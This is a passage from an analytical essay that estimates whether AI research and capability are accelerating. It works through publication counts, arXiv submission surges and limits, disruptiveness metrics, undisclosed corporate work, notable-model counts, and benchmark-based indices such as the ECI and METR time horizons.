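ETO's latest figures allow a rough estimate of growth after 2022. ETO now attributes 459,932 papers from 2019–2024 to China, or 25 percent of the world total, and 261,681 to the United States, or 14 percent. Both shares imply a world total of about 1.8 to 1.9 million. Subtracting the estimated 1.03 million papers from 2019–2022 leaves 770,000 to 840,000 for 2023 and 2024 together, which would mean growth of about 12 to 18 percent a year. If ETO has again revised its counts for earlier years upwards, the true rate is lower. Growth in this count therefore probably held steady or slowed after 2022.

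Growth also varied widely by country. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO's count rose by 212 percent in India and 119 percent in China, but by 35 percent in the United States, 14 percent in Japan and 11 percent in France. Part of any rise in the world growth rate therefore comes from fast-growing countries making up more of the total. Draux, using Dimensions, found that by 2023 output had levelled off in the United States and declined slightly in Canada, Japan and several other countries. For the narrower Dimensions count, UKSG gives only the values for 2000 and 2024, which aren't enough to show when any change in the growth rate happened.

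The published figures in the AI Index's current series imply that the number of papers grew by an average of 7.9 percent a year from 2013 to 2022, then by 19.7 percent in 2023 and 6.3 percent in 2024. Growth averaged 12.8 percent over the last two years, which is higher than the earlier average only because of 2023.

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, accounts for all of the growth in AI papers in 2024. The number of papers on it rose from about 13,100 to 34,200, while the total rose by about 15,000, so the number on other AI topics fell by about 3 percent. AI's share of computer science papers nearly doubled from 21.6 percent in 2013 to 41.8 percent in 2023, then fell to 40.9 percent in 2024.

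The earlier rise in AI's share could partly reflect a change in how researchers describe their work. The totals and shares imply that the number of computer science papers outside AI fell from about 370,000 in 2013 to 339,000 in 2023. Some researchers must have moved into AI, but others may have kept the same subject and started describing it in AI terms. A classifier that works on titles and abstracts would record that change as growth in AI research.

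As of early October 2026, none of these counts has a total for 2025. Our World in Data plans its next update for this month. Stanford HAI says collecting one year's publications can take until the middle of the next year, and its figures for 2024 may be incomplete. The share of papers with no known country rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 39 percent in 2024, probably because of changes in the catalogue's records. If OpenAlex still lacked 5 percent of the AI papers from 2024, growth that year would have been about 12 percent, nearly twice the published rate.

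## Preprints, conference papers and the effect of AI-written text

Publication databases can take more than a year to become complete, but conferences and preprint servers publish their numbers much sooner. Some of these faster counts already cover 2025 and 2026. They are harder to interpret than older counts because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made papers very easy to write.

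### Accepted papers at five conferences

AI researchers present much of their leading work at conferences that select papers by peer review. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted the papers accepted to the main programmes of five such conferences (ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning). The total rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, an average of 29.9 percent a year, which is more than twice the rate in Elsevier's 2018 report.

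| Year | All five | Growth | Without ACL | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,445 | – | 2,088 | – |
| 2018 | 3,614 | 48% | 2,941 | 41% |
| 2019 | 5,438 | 50% | 3,990 | 36% |
| 2020 | 6,389 | 17% | 5,126 | 28% |
| 2021 | 7,875 | 23% | 6,026 | 18% |
| 2022 | 8,733 | 11% | 7,082 | 18% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 39% | 9,008 | 27% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 19% | 11,644 | 29% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 38% | 15,253 | 31% |

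Average annual growth slowed from 34 percent in 2017–2021 to 26 percent in 2021–2025, although Khanbayov and Kurban describe growth as moderate until 2021 and faster from 2022. They point out that the increase in a single year came to exceed the entire 2017 total. Steady growth of 29.9 percent a year would also have produced that result in 2023, the year it happened.

Growth still rebounded after 2022. The rebound is clearer without ACL, whose paper count fluctuates (1,651 in 2022, then 3,113, 2,755 and 4,547). At the other four conferences, growth fell from 41 percent in 2018 to 18 percent in 2021 and 2022, then climbed to 31 percent by 2025. This acceleration only returned growth to its 2019 and 2020 rates.

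Papers on language models account for part of the growth at the five conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords, compared with 3,720 in 2025. Excluding these papers, the number of papers grew by about 24 percent a year from 2022 to 2025 instead of 31 percent.

Accepted papers have passed review, so they should include less machine-written filler than submissions do. But review hasn't stopped their number from growing. ICLR accepted 64 percent more papers in 2025 than in 2024, which is close to the fastest yearly growth in its submissions. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) puts that growth at up to 60 percent and the number of submissions at about 20,000 in 2026.

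He also quotes Denny Zhou, who claimed on X in September 2026 that the 2027 conference had received more submissions than all previous ones combined. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 20,000. Even if that figure is for the 2026 conference, growth of at most 60 percent a year up to then would mean that all the conferences so far had received more than 50,000 submissions in total. The 2027 conference would therefore need more than two and a half times as many submissions as the 2026 one. That isn't impossible, but a social media post is weak evidence for it.

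### Submissions to arXiv

The preprint server arXiv covers physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, gives the number of submissions to the server in September of 2016, 2024 and 2026. The figure for September 2025 comes from *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, an article on the Polish news site RMF24.

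| Period | Submissions in September | Growth per year (arithmetic) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2024 | 9,869 to 20,569 | 9.6% | 7.6 years |
| 2024–2025 | 20,569 to 26,646 | 29.5% | 2.7 years |
| 2025–2026 | 26,646 to 40,363 | 51.5% | 1.7 years |

The growth rate of arXiv submissions has risen, which is acceleration in the strict sense. If submissions had kept growing by 9.6 percent a year after 2024, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. It received 63 percent more.

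Submissions vary a lot over the year, so growth is best measured by comparing the same month in different years. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 8,432 new computer science papers in January, 13,037 in May, 10,853 in July and 12,840 in September. The count rose 52 percent from January to September, but much of that increase could be seasonal.

Growth in computer science papers had sped up only slightly before 2025. *Article statistics for 2018* lists 2,454 papers for January, and *Article statistics for 2022* lists 4,635. The January count grew by 17 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, then by 22 percent a year until 2025. When papers filed mainly under another subject are included, the growth rate rose only from 18 to 20 percent. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so if language models caused the surge, they did so only after they had become much better or many more researchers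 had started to use them.

The section for artificial intelligence, cs.AI, grew fastest. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, reports that its submissions rose more than sixfold in two years while those in other sections doubled. Gault (2026), writing for the technology site 404 Media, reports the sixfold rise for computer science as a whole. That can't be right, because six times even the low computer science count of January 2025 would be about 50,600 papers, more than arXiv received in all subjects in September 2026.

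The Insider's second figure also needs a small correction. Total submissions slightly less than doubled, so if cs.AI grew sixfold, the other sections must have grown by less than the total did. For example, if cs.AI received 1,000 papers in September 2024 and 6,000 two years later, the other sections would have grown from 19,569 to 34,363, or by about 33 percent a year. The surge would therefore extend well beyond AI research.

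A sixfold rise in cs.AI papers may overstate the growth of AI research. A paper about a chatbot could reasonably be listed under artificial intelligence (cs.AI), machine learning or language. If authors now choose cs.AI more often, some of its growth comes from papers that would previously have been listed in the other categories.

### A search that can create growth

The results of searching arXiv by date are easy to misread. In his blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit argued that submissions in theoretical high-energy physics had roughly doubled around December 2025, but the figures were 780 papers in December 2024 and 1,192 a year later, a rise of 53 percent.

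Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, used an AI coding tool to check these numbers and found them correct. But the search had dated each paper by its most recent version, so he repeated it with the original submission dates.

Counting papers by the date of their most recent version can show growth even when the number of new papers is constant. Suppose a section receives exactly 1,000 new papers every month, and authors revise 300 of them two months later. The count for an old month includes the 700 new papers that nobody revised and 300 older papers revised that month, for a total of 1,000. The latest month also includes 300 revised older papers, but it still has all 1,000 of its new ones because their authors haven't revised any yet. Its count is 1,300, so the section appears to have grown by 30 percent.

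The monthly totals from Boboris count submissions as they arrive, so they should avoid this error, but they may include papers that moderators later rejected. If moderators now reject a larger share, the number of papers posted on arXiv has grown more slowly than the number of submissions. Rejection rates have probably risen on some smaller servers. In its review of 2025, the engineering server engrXiv (2025) reported rejecting about half of its submissions after an influx of plausible but poor AI-written papers.

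The total number of preprints has grown more slowly than the number on arXiv. According to *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Взгляд, *Nature* estimated that authors would post more than 900,000 preprints on the most popular servers in 2026. That would be 25 percent more than in 2025 and about twice the number in 2022, which implies growth of roughly 17 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. The estimate counts a paper twice if it is on two servers.

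Some of this growth could come from researchers posting more of their papers as preprints. In a survey from 2021–2022, about 65 percent of physicists and astronomers planned to post most of their future papers as preprints, compared with under 10 percent of researchers in medicine. If medical researchers start posting preprints as often as physicists do, the number of preprints will rise even if they do no more research.

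### What arXiv has done about it

Boboris explains that before AI tools, there was a practical limit to how quickly anyone could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few authors who far exceeded it. That limit has largely gone. Submissions in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

Gault quotes arXiv as saying that its moderators now see more "thin papers of narrow scope", more studies sliced into several papers, and a marked increase in dense, AI-written text. Slicing is an old problem, and the hospital department in the first section did it with its drug trials. Language models make it easier, because each extra paper needs its own introduction, summary of earlier work and conclusion, and a model can write all of these.

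The server has tightened its rules four times within a year:

- In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them, as it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025).
- In January 2026, it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. According to Gault, an academic email address had previously been enough.
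- In May 2026, it announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) lists invented references and leftover comments from the model among the signs that arXiv looks for.
- On 1 October 2026, it limited each author to two submissions per calendar month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what a reasonable limit would be.

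Each of these rules can lower the count even if the amount of research stays the same. The first removed a whole type of paper from the computer science section, yet arXiv's total kept reaching new highs, so other submissions must have grown faster than the total.

The Insider reports that rejected papers count toward the October limit, but that a joint paper counts only against the author who uploads it. A group of five could therefore still submit ten papers a month by taking turns uploading.

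Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers. If 500 people had each been submitting ten papers a month, the limit would have removed 4,000 submissions, about a tenth of the September total.

Submissions did not fall. In October, arXiv received 42,152, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only 1 percent. In computer science, the monthly count had risen by 7 percent between the same two months of 2025. The limit may have slowed growth a little, or heavy users may have passed their uploads to co-authors, but one month isn't enough to tell.

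### Did researchers produce more, or only write more?

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for signs that language models had increased the amount of research, as opposed to the amount of text. He collected the records of essentially all arXiv papers from about the past twenty years and the full text of about 70,000 of them. He was partly motivated by a software study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI had increased the lines of code programmers wrote more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases.

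Brand similarly found that the number of papers in cs.AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but growth in most other categories had sped up only slightly and only recently.

Brand then counted papers per author. Among people who had already posted on arXiv before 2020, the number of papers with each person's name on them rose clearly after 2022. But when he divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was nearly flat. Suppose three researchers each write one paper a year alone, then start adding one another as co-authors. Each now has three papers a year instead of one, but together they still write three. Larger teams explain most of the rise in papers per author.

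The papers don't seem to contain more either. Brand counted figures, tables and theorems and found no increase per paper after 2022. The share of papers that link to their code kept growing at about the same pace as before ChatGPT.

Brand also looked for errors in mathematical proofs. If mathematicians were using language models to check their work before posting it, newer papers should contain fewer of the errors that these models can find. Brand had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs and the newer GPT-5.5 check a random sample of them. The comparison works even if the models make mistakes, as long as they are equally accurate on old and new papers. The error rate did not fall, and may have risen in 2025. Some of the errors were in simple algebra that a language model could probably have fixed. Brand suggests that many mathematicians aren't yet using AI to check their proofs.

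The subject of the papers did change. In Brand's sample, more than 40 percent of recent computer science papers mentioned language models or something closely related. He concludes that the biggest effect of language models on open academic science so far may have been more research about them.

These results are fairly convincing for the years up to 2025. However, Brand published in June 2026, and much of arXiv's surge came in the year to September 2026. He acknowledges that he studied only arXiv papers, so he would have missed any gains inside private companies. Counting theorems also doesn't measure whether they have become more important. Brand asked GPT-5.4 to judge that, and it found no improvement, but he puts little trust in its answer.

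Economics is a useful comparison because economists have the same AI tools. Goldsmith-Pinkham estimates that 25 to 50 percent of economics working papers showed signs of AI writing by the summer of 2026. But he had argued in June that the number of economics papers had not exploded, so much of the AI writing must have gone into papers that economists would have written anyway.

By September he was less sure. The latest counts of working papers showed substantial but uneven growth across the places where economists publish, and submissions to conferences and journals had risen less.

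Goldsmith-Pinkham's explanation is that AI researchers gained new tools and a large set of new questions at the same time, whereas economists gained mainly the tools. He adds that economists have to present and defend their work in person, which makes it harder to submit a paper they barely understand. He cites interviews about ten papers that ICLR had rejected without full review. Only one group of authors could answer every question about its paper, and the others struggled or never finished the interview. The interviews show that some authors submit work they can't explain, though ten rejected papers aren't a representative sample of the conference.

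Better evidence on the quality of ordinary preprints comes from another field. According to Взгляд, the neuroscientist Ruslan Rust and colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their peer-reviewed versions. The main conclusions changed substantially in only 10 percent of cases. But the study compares only abstracts, and it covers only preprints that a journal later accepted, so it would mostly miss the thin papers that worry arXiv's moderators.

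### Work that time or language had held back

An AI-written paper can still report real research. Avasthi (2026), who opposes arXiv's limit, argues that a scientist with AI tools and automated laboratory equipment can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. People still choose the questions and judge the results, so she considers the extra papers extra science. She complains that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have.

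Her own essay shows how little the origin of a text can reveal. She dictated her complaints to Claude, had it organise them into a post, then argued with it and revised the parts she disagreed with. A program that detects AI writing might flag the result even though the argument is hers.

In mathematics, it can be harder to decide which AI-generated papers to count. RMF24 reports that the mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss described one that correctly solved a long-standing problem but was so makeshift that it was hard to learn from. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says more generally that such papers may be correct, but that AI can be very bad at helping people understand them. Excluding all AI-generated papers from a count would omit genuine results, while including them all would give a solved problem the same weight as a page of filler.

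Language models can also help people who do good research but write English slowly. Physics Today reports that arXiv decided to require an English version of every submission, partly because moderators can't judge papers in languages they can't read. For an author who works in Chinese or Portuguese, cheap translation could determine whether a paper reaches arXiv. Such help probably accounts for some of the growth, but Brand didn't separate authors by language, so we can't tell how much from his results.

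Others may have had unfinished work. One reader of Woit's post suggested that researchers were clearing a backlog of theses they had never found time to turn into papers. Woit replied that there were far too few theses to double the literature in a year. He is probably right about theses, but researchers have other unpublished work, such as side projects and negative results.

A rough calculation shows how much of the surge faster writing could explain. Suppose a paper takes six months of research and two months of writing. If AI cuts the writing to two weeks, the researcher finishes a paper every six and a half months instead of every eight, and output rises by 23 percent. Even if writing took no time, output would rise by only a third.

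In September 2026, arXiv submissions were 63 percent above their earlier trend. Time saved on writing could explain the whole increase only if writing had taken up nearly two-fifths of every author's working time and AI had eliminated it completely. Many authors still write their own papers, so something else must have contributed, whether faster research, new authors, backlogs, thinner papers or text with no research behind it.

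Faster writing and cleared backlogs would also raise the growth rate only temporarily. A researcher who turns five abandoned projects into papers in 2026 can't publish them again in 2027, and once writing takes almost no time, little time is left to save. A forecast that extends arXiv's recent growth of 40 percent a year would need some other source of growth once these effects fade.

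## Whether more papers mean more progress

Even a perfect count of papers would help a forecaster only if more papers led to more progress. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue against the usual view that they do. On that view, each paper tries out an idea, and although most ideas lead nowhere, a few turn out to be important. Chu and Evans illustrate the view by comparing papers to grains of sand falling on a pile, any one of which could start an avalanche.

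If one paper in 10,000 contains a breakthrough, a field with 10,000 papers a year would produce one breakthrough a year on average, and a field with 100,000 would produce ten. The number of breakthroughs grows as fast as the number of papers, as long as the chance per paper stays the same. If the number of papers grows by 13 percent a year but the chance falls by 11.5 percent a year, the number of breakthroughs doesn't grow.

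### Citations in large fields

Chu and Evans argue that the chance per paper falls as a field gets larger. They studied 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, and the 1.8 billion citations among them. For each subject and year, they ranked the 50 papers that new papers cited most, then compared the ranking with the next year's. The rank correlation between the two is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

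The predicted correlation was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year, so the ranking changed a lot from year to year. It was 0.74 in a field with 100,000 papers a year, and the same papers stayed at the top for longer in larger fields.

Citations also became more concentrated. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent received 8.6 percent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent, and the share of the least-cited half had dropped from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent. In fields of that size, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer, a drop of about 60 percent over five years.

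Chu and Evans suggest two causes. Researchers who can't read everything fall back on papers they already know, and authors tie their work to those papers so reviewers will understand it. New ideas also compete for attention, so none gets enough to spread through the whole field.

Citations measure attention, however, and a field can advance while its most-cited papers stay the same. A 1976 paper describing a method for measuring protein has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, but Chu and Evans acknowledge that the field has progressed in that time.

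Success could also explain both the growth and the fixed ranking. A young field may try many approaches, settle on a productive one and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans consider this possibility in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. They found that a field's size mattered even after accounting for the passage of time, but they couldn't rule out other explanations.

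### Measuring disruption

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, tried to measure whether new work replaces what came before. They used the CD index, which looks at the papers published in the five years after a given paper and sorts them into three groups:

- F papers cite it but none of its references
- B papers cite both it and at least one of its references
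- R papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself

The index is then:

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. The score is 1 if all the later papers cite only the new paper, and −1 if they all cite both it and its references.

Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because later researchers no longer needed the models it replaced. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it made earlier theorems more useful. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

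Park and colleagues calculated the index for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant, even though researchers were publishing far more papers in total.

### The argument over missing references

A database can record a paper without its reference list. No later papers are then counted as citing its references, so B and R are both zero, and the paper scores exactly 1 if anyone cites it.

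Suppose papers with reference lists always average 0.02, and the share of papers with missing lists falls from 10 percent to 2 percent as databases improve. The overall average drops from 0.118 to about 0.04, although the research hasn't changed.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that flawed data explains the decline Park and colleagues reported. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a disruptiveness score of 1 from one of Park and colleagues' charts, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. They also checked 100 papers that another database, SciSciNet, listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have references.

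Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that SciSciNet is much worse than the database they used. About 20 percent of the records they could check weren't research, and the sample included the children's book *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Of the 100 papers Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in the original database, which had correct reference lists for 45 of them. Removing every paper with a score of 1 is also a harsh test, since some of those papers really were disruptive.

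The regressions on each side are more useful than the dispute over children's books. In Holst and colleagues' analysis of SciSciNet, accounting for papers without references shrinks the decline from 0.16 to 0.04, so missing or absent references explain about three-quarters of it in that database. When Park and colleagues made the same correction in their original data, a decline of 0.08 remained. That is nearly as large as the 0.09 by which the average Nobel-winning paper outscores the average paper. But it is far smaller than the drops of 0.36 and 0.48 in the original averages, although the regression also adjusts for other changes, such as longer reference lists.

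So disruptiveness probably did decline, but much less than the 2023 paper suggested.

### Does this apply to AI?

Chu and Evans found the same patterns within individual large fields as those fields grew, and AI is one of the ten largest subjects in their data. They also used a disruption index like Park and colleagues' to estimate what share of papers in fields of different sizes would be highly disruptive, meaning in the top 5 percent of all papers.

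| Papers a year in the field | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

As a field grows, the share of its papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply, but their number still rises. A field that grows from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000 publishes 1.7 times as many highly disruptive ones. If its total number of papers grows by 13 percent a year, the number of highly disruptive papers grows by about 2.7 percent a year.

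This is a rough guide at best. The estimates describe a typical field, and the formula may exaggerate the effect of size, because in a large field more papers cite any well-known reference, which increases R and moves scores towards zero.

Most of the evidence on AI and computing points against a decline in disruptiveness. Park and colleagues cite several studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. Holst and colleagues repeated their analysis on 1.7 million computer science papers from 1970 to 2010, and the decline disappeared once they removed papers with a disruptiveness score of 1. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology.

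AI may also be less prone to the crowding that Chu and Evans describe. A blog post about their study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), makes an exception for methods that a small laboratory can easily check, and gives deep learning as an example. Researchers can run a new image-recognition method on a standard test, and a clear improvement will attract attention even if its author is unknown. A new theory of how learning works is much harder to check, so it could still be overlooked.

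Park and colleagues studied papers published up to 2010, and Chu and Evans studied papers up to 2014, so neither study covers most of AI's growth. Both give good reasons not to assume that breakthroughs grow as fast as the number of papers, but they don't show that AI progress slowed.

### Work that companies don't publish

Companies also keep some of their findings out of the literature, as the Anthropic example in the first section showed. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 on their own, while universities produced one on their own.

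Developers released 80 of the 95 models without training code. Only four came with open-source training code, whereas in 2020 models with and without it were about equally common. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, the amount of training data or the training time.

These figures show that the release of a leading model no longer reveals how its developer built it. They don't measure how many papers the leading companies publish, because a company could keep its training code secret and still publish hundreds of papers on other subjects.

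Withheld information has already distorted another trend, the growth in models' parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them). Reported counts rose steeply until 2022 and have stayed near one trillion for three years. Stanford HAI thinks these counts probably understate the real growth, because the companies with some of the largest models stopped reporting theirs. The computing power used in training, which outsiders can estimate, kept rising.

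Even this kind of flattening wouldn't appear in a count of papers. If a leading laboratory published 200 fewer papers a year, the AI Index's total of 258,000 for 2024 would fall by less than 0.1 percent, however important those 200 papers were.

A hypothetical field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 20 of which improve the best systems. A few years later it publishes 3,000 a year, and researchers make 40 such improvements, but companies keep 35 of them secret. The number of papers has tripled and the number of improvements has doubled, but the number of published improvements has fallen from 20 to 5. A forecaster who counts papers would overestimate the growth in improvements, and one who looks only for important papers would think progress had collapsed.

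Secrecy can even increase the number of papers. If three university groups each spend a year rediscovering a method that a company uses but hasn't published, all three can publish papers on it without improving the best systems.

The 91.6 percent figure may overstate companies' share of the ideas, because few universities can afford to train a leading model, and a company's model may rely on methods from university papers. The literature lacks only the discoveries that companies don't publish.

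### Counting notable models

Counting models avoids part of this problem because a company can hide a method more easily than a product it sells. The Stanford HAI figures come from a list kept by Epoch AI.

| Year | Notable models | Change (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 55 | – |
| 2018 | 37 | −33% |
| 2019 | 68 | +84% |
| 2020 | 50 | −26% |
| 2021 | 78 | +56% |
| 2022 | 91 | +17% |
| 2023 | 119 | +31% |
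| 2024 | 98 | −18% |
| 2025 | 95 | −3% |

The number of notable models fell by a fifth between 2023 and 2025, but research output grew. The number of papers in the AI Index rose by 6.3 percent in 2024, and the five large conferences accepted 38 percent more papers in 2025.

Neither trend is a good measure of progress. The number of models also fell in 2018 and 2020, by larger percentages than in 2024, and each time it reached a new high the following year. Two falls in a row are more unusual, but the second was a drop of only three models.

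Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, having historical significance or being cited in many papers. Citations and a reputation for historical significance take time to build up, so a list compiled in February 2026 probably omits some 2025 models that will qualify later. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models, so different editions of the AI Index can give different totals for the same year. Epoch AI would need to add 24 models to 2025, and none to 2023, for the two years to have equal totals.

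The citation rule may also work against companies that release models without papers. Other researchers have less to cite, so these models are more likely to need another criterion to qualify.

Even a complete list would count every model equally, so a year with 50 large advances would look worse than a year with 100 small ones. Training costs could also reduce the number of models without slowing progress, if developers put their computing power into fewer, larger projects. Because three companies (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) made 42 of the 95 models in 2025, a change in how often they release models could noticeably change the total.

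### Have output and progress come apart?

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scientific progress stayed constant or slowed by every available measure between 1900 and 2015, even as the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold. They call this the production-progress paradox.

Besides Park and colleagues' study and economists' estimates of falling research productivity, they cite three kinds of evidence:

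- The number of distinct phrases in the titles of papers, a rough measure of how many ideas science covers, grew until the early 2000s and then stagnated.
- Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones.
- In 1970, about 90 percent of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old. By 2015, the share was 50 percent.

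Faster progress could also explain the last result. Nobel committees give only a few prizes a year, so if prizeworthy discoveries become more common, winners wait longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that all the measures have flaws. They note, for example, that the disruption index doesn't count AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as disruptive. But they think the measures together show that progress has slowed relative to the number of papers and researchers. They are less sure what has happened to total progress.

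Given that uncertainty, one good reply is that each advance may now take more effort, as the first section suggested. A gold mine with thinning ore has to dig up more rock every year to produce the same amount of gold. The amount of rock is a poor measure of the gold produced, but the mine would produce less gold if it dug less. On this view, growth in papers isn't evidence of acceleration, but a fall in research could still slow progress.

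Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that science is running out of easy discoveries, because new fields keep opening up. They blame the number of papers, for the reasons Chu and Evans give, and a career system that rewards researchers for publishing. If they are right, some of the extra papers do harm, and AI tools that make papers easier to write will add to that harm. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that their argument is about AI like the language models of mid-2025, while the optimists they were answering were predicting what very different future systems would do.

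Narayanan and Kapoor say little about AI research itself. They mention that some researchers now put their names on nearly 100 papers a year, and that the perceived pace of actual progress "seems mostly flat", but they offer no measurement. A flat pace could mean steady progress, which would fit the regular doubling of METR's time horizons, or very little progress, which would not.

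## Direct measures of AI capability

Researchers can also measure progress by testing AI systems directly, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. But each benchmark can measure progress only for a while. Language models from 2018 and 2019 would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models would get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons are two attempts to measure progress over longer periods.

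### Combining many benchmarks into one score

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind the ECI. It resembles item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. If Ana takes an easy exam and a medium one, and Ben takes the medium one and a hard one, their results on the medium exam link the easy exam to the hard one. With enough of these links, examiners can place every student and every exam on the same scale.

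For AI models, the formula is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25 percent and a model at 150 should score 72 percent. WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same models should score 39 and 59 percent.

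A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any straight-line rise in the capability estimates over time would be a finding rather than an assumption. The ECI's units are arbitrary, and it uses the same two reference points as the mathematics index in the first section (130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5).

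A single capability score can't describe everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its score predicted on a coding benchmark, while Gemini models did better than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which would make the index too high.

A high score doesn't mean a model can do a person's job, either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the institute. None met the institute's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores.

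### Measuring capability in human time

METR's time horizon uses units that are easier to understand. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculates it from 228 software tasks.

First, METR times software engineers on each task, usually over about four attempts. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 20 and 80 minutes give 40. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

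Each AI system then tries the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

Here p is the system's chance of success and t is the number of minutes the task takes a human, regardless of how long it takes the system. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so t = 2^(a/b). If a is 6 and b is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the system would succeed on 73 percent of 32-minute tasks and 27 percent of 128-minute tasks.

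### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, the second version of the coding benchmark above

It fitted eight curves to each one. In the table, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first observation.

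| Curve | Formula | What happens to the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | It stays the same |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | It can change once, along with a jump in level |
| Piecewise line | One straight line, or two with a break located from the data | It changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises more and more slowly |
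| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

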